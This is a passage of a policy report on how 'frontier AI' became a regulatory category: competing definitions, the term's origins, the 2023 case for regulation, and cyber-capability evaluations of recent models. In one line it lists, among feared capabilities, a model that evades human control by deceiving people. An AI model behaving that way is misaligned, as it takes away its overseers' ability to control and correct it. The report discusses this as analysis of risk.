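# Frontier AI: How a Label for the Most Advanced Models Became a Policy Category

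## What "frontier AI" means and what a reader needs to know first

Frontier AI is a name for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Until 2023 it was a loose phrase. It is now also a category in policy and law, and developers of models in that category have duties that other developers don't. California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight laws for frontier AI based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute describes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

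In California, whether a model counts as "frontier" can determine whether its developer must report a safety incident. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), from 2025, requires a company that has trained a frontier model to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident" involving that model, such as a theft of the model that leads to someone's death or injury. If the same theft and injury involved one of the company's general-purpose models that is not a frontier model, the statute would encourage the company to report it but not require it to.

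Yet the term "frontier AI" has no settled meaning. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing criteria, including relative capability, risk and training compute, and notes that some people simply call the term hype. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, collects 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI. It also notes that judges in many jurisdictions read statutory terms by their ordinary meaning, so a law that left "frontier AI" undefined could cover something other than what specialists meant. Even a careful definition does not settle which companies the rules should cover. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed that question among the design choices facing California.

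### Models, training and compute

The AI models discussed in this report are very large mathematical functions that take in text or images and produce text, images or a decision. How a model turns input into output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set by training. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, software feeds the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. In later training, developers may fine-tune the model on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which means scoring the model's attempts at a task and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

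A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks. Frontier models, as SB 53 defines them, are a subset of foundation models.

A model is only one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines a model with an interface, filters and tools. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, makes the same distinction for agents such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Cowork, which connect a model to software that lets it operate a computer. He argues that these agents are systems and that rules written for models will not cover them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use a broader definition of frontier AI that deliberately includes systems as well as models.

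Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimals. Sexton compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. FLOP measures a total, but the similar abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second, a measure of speed, and writers mix the two. The thresholds in current laws are numbers of FLOP with 25 or 26 zeros.

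Lawmakers took an interest in training compute because, for a given type of model, more of it has gone together with more capability, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins. That link is now weaker. Brundage and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has grown in importance relative to pre-training, and so has "test-time compute", the computing power used to run the finished model, which a developer can increase to get better answers. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total, but the total leaves out test-time compute because it is not part of training.

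### Release and testing

Deploying a model roughly means letting other people use it. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets someone outside the company use, copy or modify the model, or build it into other software. Giving outsiders the model mainly for testing does not count, and neither does the company's own internal use, although other parts of the statute address risks from internal use.

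Companies release models in different ways, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, gives three examples. Google kept its Gopher model fully closed. OpenAI offered GPT-4 through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's machines. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.3, making it an open-weight model. The difference matters a good deal for regulation. A company that serves its model through an API can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and retrain it, including its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

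A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions. Some benchmarks cover general ability in mathematics, coding or reading, while others test for a dangerous capability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, says that good benchmarks for general-purpose models are notoriously hard to build, and that evaluators generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until training is finished.

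### The two senses of "frontier"

The term "frontier AI" can mean two things, and switching between them causes much confusion. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Timothy Fist of the Center for a New American Security distinguished the two meanings after running a series of workshops on regulation in 2023.

In the relative sense, the frontier consists of the most advanced models at a given time. Toner and Fist describe models "at or beyond the current cutting edge", and they distinguish a "thin" frontier, containing only models with unprecedented capabilities or scale, from a "thicker" one that also includes models slightly behind. Most working definitions use the thicker version. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Our mission*, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.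 The Forum, which AI companies fund, chose this broad definition to include more organisations that could contribute to its work. Brundage and colleagues similarly include models that are no more than a year behind the state of the art across a broad set of general benchmarks. Under all these definitions, older models stop counting as frontier as better ones arrive.

In the risk sense, a frontier model is any model that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, however capable it is compared with other models. The main 2023 proposal for regulating frontier AI used a definition of this type. This definition is appealing because severe risk was the reason for wanting to regulate these models. The class only grows, because new models join and old ones stay. Toner and Fist concede that this stretches the ordinary meaning of "frontier", since the class comes to include models far behind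 the most advanced ones.

The same model can be frontier in the relative sense but not in the risk sense. In 2023, a model with exactly the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, was clearly frontier in the relative sense because it led the field. In the risk sense, it would be frontier only if a regulator had good reason to think it could help someone cause a catastrophe.

GPT-4 would not qualify as a frontier model under the Forum's rule in 2026. The rule requires a model to outperform every model that has been widely deployed for a year or more. GPT-4 is now one of those models, and it cannot outperform itself. It is also absent from Sexton's May 2026 list of seven frontier models, which come from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

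The risk sense gives the opposite result. If GPT-4 could do serious harm in 2023, it has the same abilities in 2026, so it presumably still belongs in the category. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. By then, GPT-4's level of capability was well over two years old. A regulator who had classed GPT-4 as a risk would therefore have to add a long list of later models, many of them free to download.

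The risk class can also shrink. A model could leave it if people built better defences against the harm in question, or if years of public use persuaded the regulator that the original worry was mistaken. Neither reason depends on newer models overtaking it.

Real definitions often blur the line. The glossary of *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that is "cutting-edge, state-of-the-art, or highly capable", and adds that such models may also have hazardous capabilities. Careful readers could disagree about whether a GPT-4 equivalent in 2026 meets that definition, since it is plainly not cutting-edge but might still pass as "highly capable".

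SB 53 mixes the senses in another way. Its legislative findings use relative language about tracking the frontier and sparing smaller companies behind it, and the statute has California's Department of Technology recommend each year whether to update the definition so that it still fits models at the frontier. But the definition uses a fixed threshold of training compute. A model that has passed the threshold never falls back below it, so the class can only grow, much as it would in the risk sense, until the legislature changes the threshold. The legislature also conceded that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, which may require another law.

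### The narrow model that most definitions miss

Some models could be dangerous without being general. Toner and Fist gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot hold a conversation or write software. They thought advanced models of this narrow kind could pose serious risks, but left open how a frontier rule should treat them.

Researchers have used AI models to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, according to the British think tank BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment. BISI argues that this capability exists regardless of the safeguards frontier developers put on their own models, and that much of the biological software is already openly available.

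A specialised model of this sort would probably fall outside SB 53 however dangerous it became. The statute covers only foundation models, which must have broad training data, general outputs and adaptability to a wide range of tasks. A model trained on genetic sequences to generate more of them is unlikely to meet any of these criteria. The relative definitions exclude it too, since it would score badly on general benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition excludes such models, but say auditors should not ignore them and suggest separate thresholds for particular kinds of risk. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, took a similar approach by setting a compute threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models.

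### Four ways to draw the line

Whichever sense of "frontier AI" lawmakers have in mind, they need a test that a company can apply to its own model. The test is usually a threshold, a rule that puts heavier duties on whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts the possible quantities into four groups.

1. **Compute:** the rule covers a model if its training took more than a set number of operations, as in SB 53.
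2. **Measured capability:** the rule covers a model that does well enough on chosen tests, as in Executive Order 14409 (2026), under which the director of the National Security Agency designates "covered frontier models" using classified assessments of their cyber abilities.
3. **Developer size:** the rule covers companies above a certain headcount or revenue, such as the $500 million a year beyond which SB 53 gives a frontier developer extra duties.
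4. **Use:** the rule covers a model that enough people or businesses rely on, a factor the European Commission may weigh under the EU's AI Act, where 10,000 registered business users is one marker of reach.

Legislators can combine these criteria. SB 53, for example, uses compute to decide which models count and revenue to decide which of their developers face stricter obligations. The choice of criteria also affects when anyone can tell whether a model qualifies. A developer can estimate training compute while still planning the budget, but can measure capability only once the model exists and use only after release. By then, a rule about how to select training data, for example, would come too late to affect the model. For outsiders, compute may be harder to check than capability. They can rerun a capability test if they have access to the model, but may need to see into the data centres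 where it was trained to check a company's compute figure.

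## From AGI and superintelligence to "frontier AI", 2018 to mid-2023

For about five years before governments took up the phrase "frontier AI", writers usually used it to mean cutting-edge research. In the spring of 2023, AI companies and policy researchers began using it for a class of models that might need regulating. Many of them already had other words for the AI that worried them. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. "Superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. These terms sounded speculative or obscure to many people. "Frontier AI" sounded more down-to-earth, so it is reasonable to suspect that it was a more respectable name for the same worry.

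### Uses before 2023

In October 2023 Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, searched for "frontier AI" in the Oxford English Dictionary, the news database Nexis and the academic database Scopus. She reported the results in *Frontier AI* (2023). The dictionary had no entry for the phrase, but it listed "frontier" as an adjective meaning pioneering or cutting-edge. The entry's first example, from a 1955 American military magazine, is about guided missiles. The other is a 2018 tweet that lists AI among "frontier technologies", along with blockchain and biometrics.

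Nerlich found the phrase "frontier AI" in Nexis only from around 2018, and several of the early examples came from Chinese news sources. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported that Wan Gang, China's science minister, had promised to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". In Scopus, only nine articles contained "frontier AI" and three contained "frontier artificial intelligence". The earliest article in each group dated from 2019 and had Chinese authors. One was about medical care and the other about finance.

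These writers all used the phrase to describe research, technologies or applications as new, not to name a class of models. The usage was sometimes loose, as when the finance article counted expert systems, a technique from decades earlier, among its "frontier" technologies. In some of the Chinese examples, the word may only be a translator's choice. Nerlich wrote that the subject needed more research, and her databases would have missed a phrase circulating mainly in company documents or on think tanks' websites. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2024) dates the use of "frontier AI" for the models behind chatbots to "as early as 2018", but Nerlich's examples from that year don't support this.

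The image of the frontier is much older, and very American. In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that westward expansion was the key to understanding the United States. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, called science an "endless frontier" in 1945. People later called the internet an "electronic frontier", and John Perry Barlow and others named a civil liberties organisation after it. Sanders and Schneier tell this history as a warning about AI, but most people who borrowed the image used it to suggest discovery and opportunity.

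### The dispute over who coined it

On 16 October 2023 the British government announced the agenda for its AI Safety Summit, which was to focus on the risks of "Frontier AI". Jack Stilgoe, who researches responsible innovation, complained on X that ministers had let the AI industry set the agenda, and said that OpenAI had coined the term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches risks from AI, asked him for the source. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in a July 2023 white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), though he understood that people had used the phrase earlier. He pointed out that most of the paper's authors were not from OpenAI.

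He was right about the authors. Four of the 24 listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and a fifth worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Four listed the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. However, OpenAI published the paper on its website, as Nerlich notes.

The term had been used for models, and even defined, before the white paper. In March 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it existed largely because someone had to do safety research on "frontier" AI systems. The quotation marks are Anthropic's. The company meant the largest and most capable models of the time. It argued that studying smaller ones was not enough, because some safety problems might appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models.

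In April 2023, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) proposed making the phrase a legal category. Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and was an unpaid member of Anthropic's board. He proposed that the United States control exports of "frontier AI models" and require a licence to develop them. He defined them as models whose general capabilities exceed some threshold or, more simply, models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as the amount $1 billion would buy at the time. He said none of the ideas were original to him, so he probably did not coin the term.

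Google DeepMind researchers followed in May with *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which referred to "frontier AI developers" and loosely defined a frontier model by two conditions. The model had to be close to or above the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and it had to differ from other models in its scale, design or mix of abilities. The second condition, an unusual one, would exclude a close copy of a leading model, however capable. Shevlane and colleagues included it partly because researchers understand new kinds of model less well. The same month, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested limiting how fast AI capability "at the frontier" could grow each year. OpenAI used the word in passing to mean the leading edge of progress, not a class of models.

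By 20 July, Washington think tanks were using the term. In its *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) advised the White House science office on "frontier" systems, which it described as general-purpose foundation models "at the frontier of capabilities and risks". That description merges the relative sense of the term with the risk sense. Two of the white paper's authors, Markus Anderljung and Tim Fist, were affiliated with CNAS, which helps explain how the term reached it.

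On the evidence so far, Stilgoe was therefore wrong about the coinage. The phrase predates OpenAI's use of it, and Anthropic and Muehlhauser both applied it to models before OpenAI's post in May. But he had a better case if he meant that the AI industry shaped the term, since 13 of the DeepMind paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

The tone of "frontier" changed along with its meaning. Nerlich observed that the word had been positive in the 2018 examples, whereas the white paper tied it to severe risks to public safety. She compared the result to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. The phrase could suggest innovation to a minister and danger to a safety researcher.

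### Choosing a term for the audience

Some people in the field openly discussed which terms to use. The clearest example is *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* (2023), a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about extreme risks from AI write. The author wrote it mainly to help people trying to influence government policy choose terms that fit the systems they had in mind and did not put off their audience, especially a non-technical one.

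| Term | What it covers, according to the guide | How an audience may take it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | The few most advanced models at a given time | Suggests discovery to some and colonial expansion to others; may make the speaker seem sympathetic to industry |
| Advanced AI | Unclear unless the speaker explains it | Neutral and free of jargon |
| General-purpose AI | Systems that can do a wide range of tasks, including GPT-4 | Less speculative than AGI, and less associated with AI developers |
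| AGI | Also a wide range of tasks, but with a higher bar for capability | Science fiction to many people; "marketing hype" to some |
| Transformative AI | AI with enormous effects, whether from one system or many | Jargon, which could help a writer who wants to avoid hype |
| Superintelligence | Systems much smarter than people | Weird or like science fiction; likely to be polarising |

The guide's author also thought the word "frontier" was generally well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, citing John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the proposed Endless Frontier Act. This is thin evidence, because the examples show only that American politicians like the word for programmes of national ambition, not how they would react to it as the name of something to regulate.

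People who commented on a draft had other reasons for choosing their terms. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI mostly disliked "AGI" because it sounded distinct and specific but he did not know what it meant. He was also wary of any term that implied a single point at which AI risks become catastrophic. In a comment on the published guide, a reader quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who regretted the company's attachment to "AGI" because the term stressed generality above all else. He said GPT-3 was general, but nobody was comfortable calling it AGI. Someone could share these complaints about precision without caring how the term sounded to officials.

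### Was "frontier AI" a respectable substitute?

The case that it was rests on advice of this kind and on the number of people who used both vocabularies. For example, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, sent to 92 experts in April and May 2023, of 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that these labs should assess risks before deploying a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and have third parties audit it. Two months later, two of the survey's seven authors, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, co-wrote the white paper with others, and it recommended much the same practices to developers of "frontier AI".

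Seven of the white paper's authors had also signed the DeepMind paper in May. OpenAI thanked Miles Brundage and Jade Leung, who both co-wrote the white paper, in its post on superintelligence. The white paper's acknowledgements include Muehlhauser, who had already proposed licensing frontier models. He said openly that he favoured rules for these models because he thought they would improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI.

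This shows that a fairly small group of people knew both sets of terms and had one underlying concern, but not that they gave up one set for the other. Anderljung co-authored the survey of "AGI labs" and the paper on "frontier AI developers" in the same month.

The guide is also weaker evidence than it first appears. It mentions the Frontier Model Forum, which companies founded in late July 2023, so it came too late to have caused the change, and it notes that industry already seemed to have settled on "frontier". Its default term is "advanced AI". It suggests "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced models of the moment, not as a polite word for AGI, and presents "general-purpose AI" as a less speculative term related to AGI. It also warns that models behind the frontier could be dangerous.

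It is harder to establish how officials reacted to the older terms. The guide offers its author's impressions of non-specialist audiences in general. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* makes the more careful point that a term people see as speculative can delay regulation, even if they are wrong about the technology. But Schuett and colleagues observed in May 2023 that AGI, once a fringe subject, had entered politics and that some policymakers were using the word. The British government also chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just written a newspaper article about "God-like AI", to lead its Foundation Model Taskforce, which suggests that it did not consider science-fiction language disqualifying.

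OpenAI also used such language. In May, six weeks before the white paper, it published a post with "superintelligence" in the title and called for an international authority modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. The company is therefore unlikely to have chosen a milder word to hide an embarrassing concern, though its staff may still have used different words for different readers.

In a footnote to the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues explained that they avoided "general-purpose AI" because the draft EU AI Act already used it and they wanted a name for a narrower class. When the British government renamed its taskforce that September, it replaced "foundation model" with "frontier AI". In both cases, "frontier AI" took the place of a term for existing technology, not of "AGI".

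### A change of wording or a change of subject?

If only the wording had changed, the old and new terms would be interchangeable. In the survey, they almost are. Schuett and colleagues defined AGI labs as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They also included Microsoft and Meta because those companies did similar research, such as training very large models. "Frontier AI developers" would have covered all five more neatly, since it depends on what a company builds rather than what it hopes to build.

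Muehlhauser used "transformative AI" for the outcome he was worried about and "frontier AI models" for the things he wanted the government to license, so the terms can't be swapped in his proposal. If he had proposed licensing transformative AI, a company could not have known whether it needed a licence. As *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out, people may be able to tell that a system is transformative only after it has spread through the economy. Anthropic made a similar distinction, using "transformative AI" for what it expected in the future and "frontier" for the models it needed to study now.

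The relative sense of "frontier AI" doesn't fit OpenAI's post either, because OpenAI explicitly left existing systems out of its proposal and said that their risks were comparable to those of other internet technologies. Using the term that way would have subjected GPT-4 to inspections and audits that OpenAI wanted to reserve for much more powerful systems.

The best argument that "frontier AI" was not simply a substitute for "AGI" or "superintelligence" is that it could refer to models that existed and that a regulator could find. But Anderljung and colleagues, who defined the term by risk, thought that the models in use in July 2023 did not yet appear to have the dangerous capabilities they had in mind, though they expected that the next generation might. Muehlhauser's example of $1 billion was probably more than any developer had yet spent on training a single model. Under either definition,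 there may have been no frontier models at the time it was written.

Even so, a regulator could look for the next generation of models by asking which companies were planning very large training runs. This did not require the new word, since OpenAI had also suggested a threshold of capability or compute for superintelligence projects. The white paper was about models that companies might train next, rather than systems that OpenAI thought might arrive within ten years, but much of the reason for concern was the same.

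*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* argues that words like "AGI" have a democratic use even for people who doubt that anyone will build it soon, because several leading companies say that AGI is their goal and the public may not want them to pursue it. Some of that use was lost in the move to "frontier AI", since rules for frontier models can require a company to test its next model without addressing whether it should pursue AGI. Some critics raised that question anyway. Before the British summit, the Institute for the Future of Work wrote of "god-like" frontier AI, so it still connected the milder term with the older idea. The older vocabulary later returned to official use in a US order of September 2026 on "Super Intelligence".

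## The 2023 case for regulating the most capable models as a distinct class

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung and colleagues dated 6 July 2023, made the fullest early case for regulating frontier models separately. It argued that the next generation of foundation models might be able to cause disasters and that developers might not discover the danger in time. It therefore called for governments to oversee the few companies building such models from the development stage onwards, instead of waiting until someone uses a model in a hospital or a power station.

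Eight of the 24 authors listed affiliations with AI developers: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI, Cohere's research lab. Most of the others worked at universities or think tanks, and two were at the law firm Akin Gump. The contribution notes credit three people with writing, research and setting the paper's direction, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. According to a disclaimer, being listed as an author did not mean agreeing with every claim or speaking for an employer. In a summary of the paper, Anderljung and colleagues called it "healthy" for readers to suspect a bias towards companies' interests. That suspicion is most useful where the argument rests on the authors' judgement, since readers can check the evidence themselves.

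### What counted as a frontier model

Anderljung and colleagues used "frontier AI" in its risk-based sense, to mean highly capable foundation models that could severely endanger public safety. The dangers they had in mind were large-scale physical harm or worldwide disruption of things society depends on, whether through misuse or accident. Their examples were a model that lets a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, one that produces very persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, one with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks, and one that evades human control by deceiving people.

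"Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities because many of the precautions it recommends come before anyone knows what a model can do. For example, a developer has to decide how well to protect a model from theft during training, before it can run the final tests. A definition limited to models that already have dangerous capabilities would also, in the authors' view, have covered no models in July 2023.

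The definition leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones, though a foundation model still counts if someone could fine-tune it to be dangerous in a single field. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to look for poisons and generated more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws could deal with models like this, because their developers intend or at least foresee the harm and so are easier to hold liable. But this system was a tool for finding medicines until the researchers reversed its goal, so the developer of such a tool might be as surprised by its misuse as the developer of a chatbot.

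### Why the definition was not ready for law

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for regulation. In an appendix, they said a legal definition should cover only models that there is good reason to think dangerous, and should let a developer tell before training whether a planned model is covered. These requirements are hard to meet together, since the best evidence of danger comes from testing a model that already exists.

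A legal definition would also have to clarify three parts of the phrase, the first of which is "sufficiently dangerous". An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it, but might add to it until it burdened harmless models. A legislature could limit this by naming the factors to consider, such as the scale and probability of the harm, though the authors expected such estimates to be very difficult and contentious.

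The term "foundation model" is hard to define precisely because the usual tests, broad training data and a wide range of uses, are vague. A large collection of web pages is clearly broad and a set of weather records is not, but many datasets fall in between. "Frontier AI Regulation" suggests that a regulator could instead list the types of model that count, or the behaviours that qualify a model, such as answering questions competently on many topics.

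The word "could" was the hardest part of the definition to apply, because nobody had a reliable way to predict whether a planned model would be dangerous. One option was to presume that any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁶ FLOP might be. Developers can calculate this in advance, and "Frontier AI Regulation" estimated that so much compute would cost around $100 million or more, which would exempt small developers. But better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models. The paper suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as models improved on standard tests. It also considered covering only models likely to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. This would be hard to apply, since a new model might use less compute than the safe one but have better data or a better algorithm.

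They found none of these approaches fully satisfying. Some of the authors would have preferred to define frontier AI as development that aims at new and broad capabilities, which is closer to the relative sense of the term. Toner and Fist, after their workshops later that year, also thought the relative sense more feasible for regulation. They wanted the government to track how the most advanced models were developing, which does not require deciding first which ones are dangerous.

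### The argument in four premises

The case for a distinct class has four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and developers may fail to notice them.
2. Developers cannot reliably prevent people from misusing a model once it is in use.
3. Models spread quickly, through open release, imitation or theft.
4. Companies will not control these risks well enough without government intervention.

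All four matter only if models are becoming dangerous enough to justify special rules, which in 2023 was a forecast. Anderljung and colleagues called the probability that the next generation of models would be that dangerous "ambiguous", but high enough to justify targeted regulation.

### Did models become dangerous enough?

Cyberattacks provide the clearest test of the forecast so far. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network was small and weakly defended, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take it over. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts.

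AISI then built harder simulations. In December it published the results for the hardest in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The simulated network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but the company's two newer models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

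These tests were run with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so they don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models some extra access at the start. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, used real software and hardware instead. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reported that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite".

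A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold.

This is strong enough evidence to bring the Astra models under the 2023 definition, which requires only good reason to think a model could be that dangerous. It is harder to tell whether they make the world less safe overall. Anderljung and colleagues said an assessment should compare the harm people could do with a model to the harm they could do without it, and take defences into account. They noted that AI that finds software flaws might help defenders more than attackers, if the defenders can fix the flaws first.

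The forecast was also early, at least for cyberattacks. Developers released many models in the nearly three years between the white paper and Mythos Preview's result. Strict rules for this risk could have waited for a while, but the white paper argued for preparation, and regulators need time to hire experts and develop tests.

### Can dangerous capabilities arise unexpectedly?

As developers train larger models on more data, the models' average error in predicting text falls smoothly and predictably. Particular skills have not always improved this way. In one set of results reviewed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability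 "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Anderljung and colleagues worried that dangerous abilities might appear in the same way.

The best-known objection, made by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), is that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*. If the digits are independent, which is a good enough approximation here, the model gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A researcher who gives marks only for fully correct answers sees almost no progress and then a sudden jump, even though the model improves steadily.

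Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family of models. When they counted how many digits were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, the jumps in arithmetic became smooth improvements. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had identified in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of marking. By choosing a suitable measure, they created a similar jump in image-processing models.

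If capabilities grow this smoothly, a government could watch the trend and wait. Schaeffer suggested to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable capabilities. The paper is more cautious and says models may still have emergent abilities, even though some of the claimed ones are mirages.

Anderljung and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of the paper. They argued that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. People want to know whether a self-driving car crashes, not how close it came to staying on the road. The same applies to a 32-step cyberattack. A model that completed each step with 90% reliability and could not retry would finish the attack about 3% of the time. At 98% reliability, it would finish about half the time. A regulator who looked only at finished attacks would be surprised by the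 jump, even though nothing inside the model had changed suddenly.

AISI's results for The Last Ones show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model after Mythos Preview, completed an average of 16 steps but never the whole attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the attack three times. Anyone tracking the number of steps would have had some warning, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' advice to use gradual measures for forecasting.

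It is hard to know which gradual measure to follow. Anderljung and colleagues asked whether a wrong answer in mathematics is "less wrong" when it is numerically closer to the right one, or when it results from a single mistaken step. In an example from Berti and colleagues, the correct answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, which has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, that switching to a smoother score did not solve the problem of predicting performance on multiple-choice tests. They studied five families of models. On one test, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer closely followed training compute for about 90% of the questions, but this fell to about 40% when they measured that probability relative to those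 of the wrong answers. The probabilities of the wrong answers also change as models grow, so a forecaster would need to predict those too.

Researchers still disagree about whether the jumps are real. Berti and colleagues describe a study of several thousand publicly available models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. They also describe experiments in which researchers trained at least 200 small models of each size, varying the random starting conditions. Near a certain size, some models learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but a company that can afford only one full-scale training run couldn't determine that chance from its single result.

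Regulators need to know whether anyone can forecast a specific dangerous ability in time, and they don't have to settle this dispute to find out. The record from 2026 suggests that forecasters can get the direction right and still be wrong about the speed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The research group Epoch AI, using about fifteen cyber benchmarks, put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

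A forecast that is seven months out is much less alarming than one that misses a capability altogether, and tests caught the error. The error is still a reason to require tests, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed, instead of relying on forecasts. AISI thinks that skill at cyberattacks increasingly arises as a by-product of general progress in areas such as programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A company could therefore create a dangerous ability without trying to.

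Part of the first premise does not depend on the dispute over emergence. A model can become more capable after its release, when people fine-tune it, connect it to tools or find better ways to use it. Users discovered that some models solved more problems when told to think step by step. Tests before release cannot cover every technique people may invent later or every task a general model might be able to do.

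### Keeping a released model from misuse

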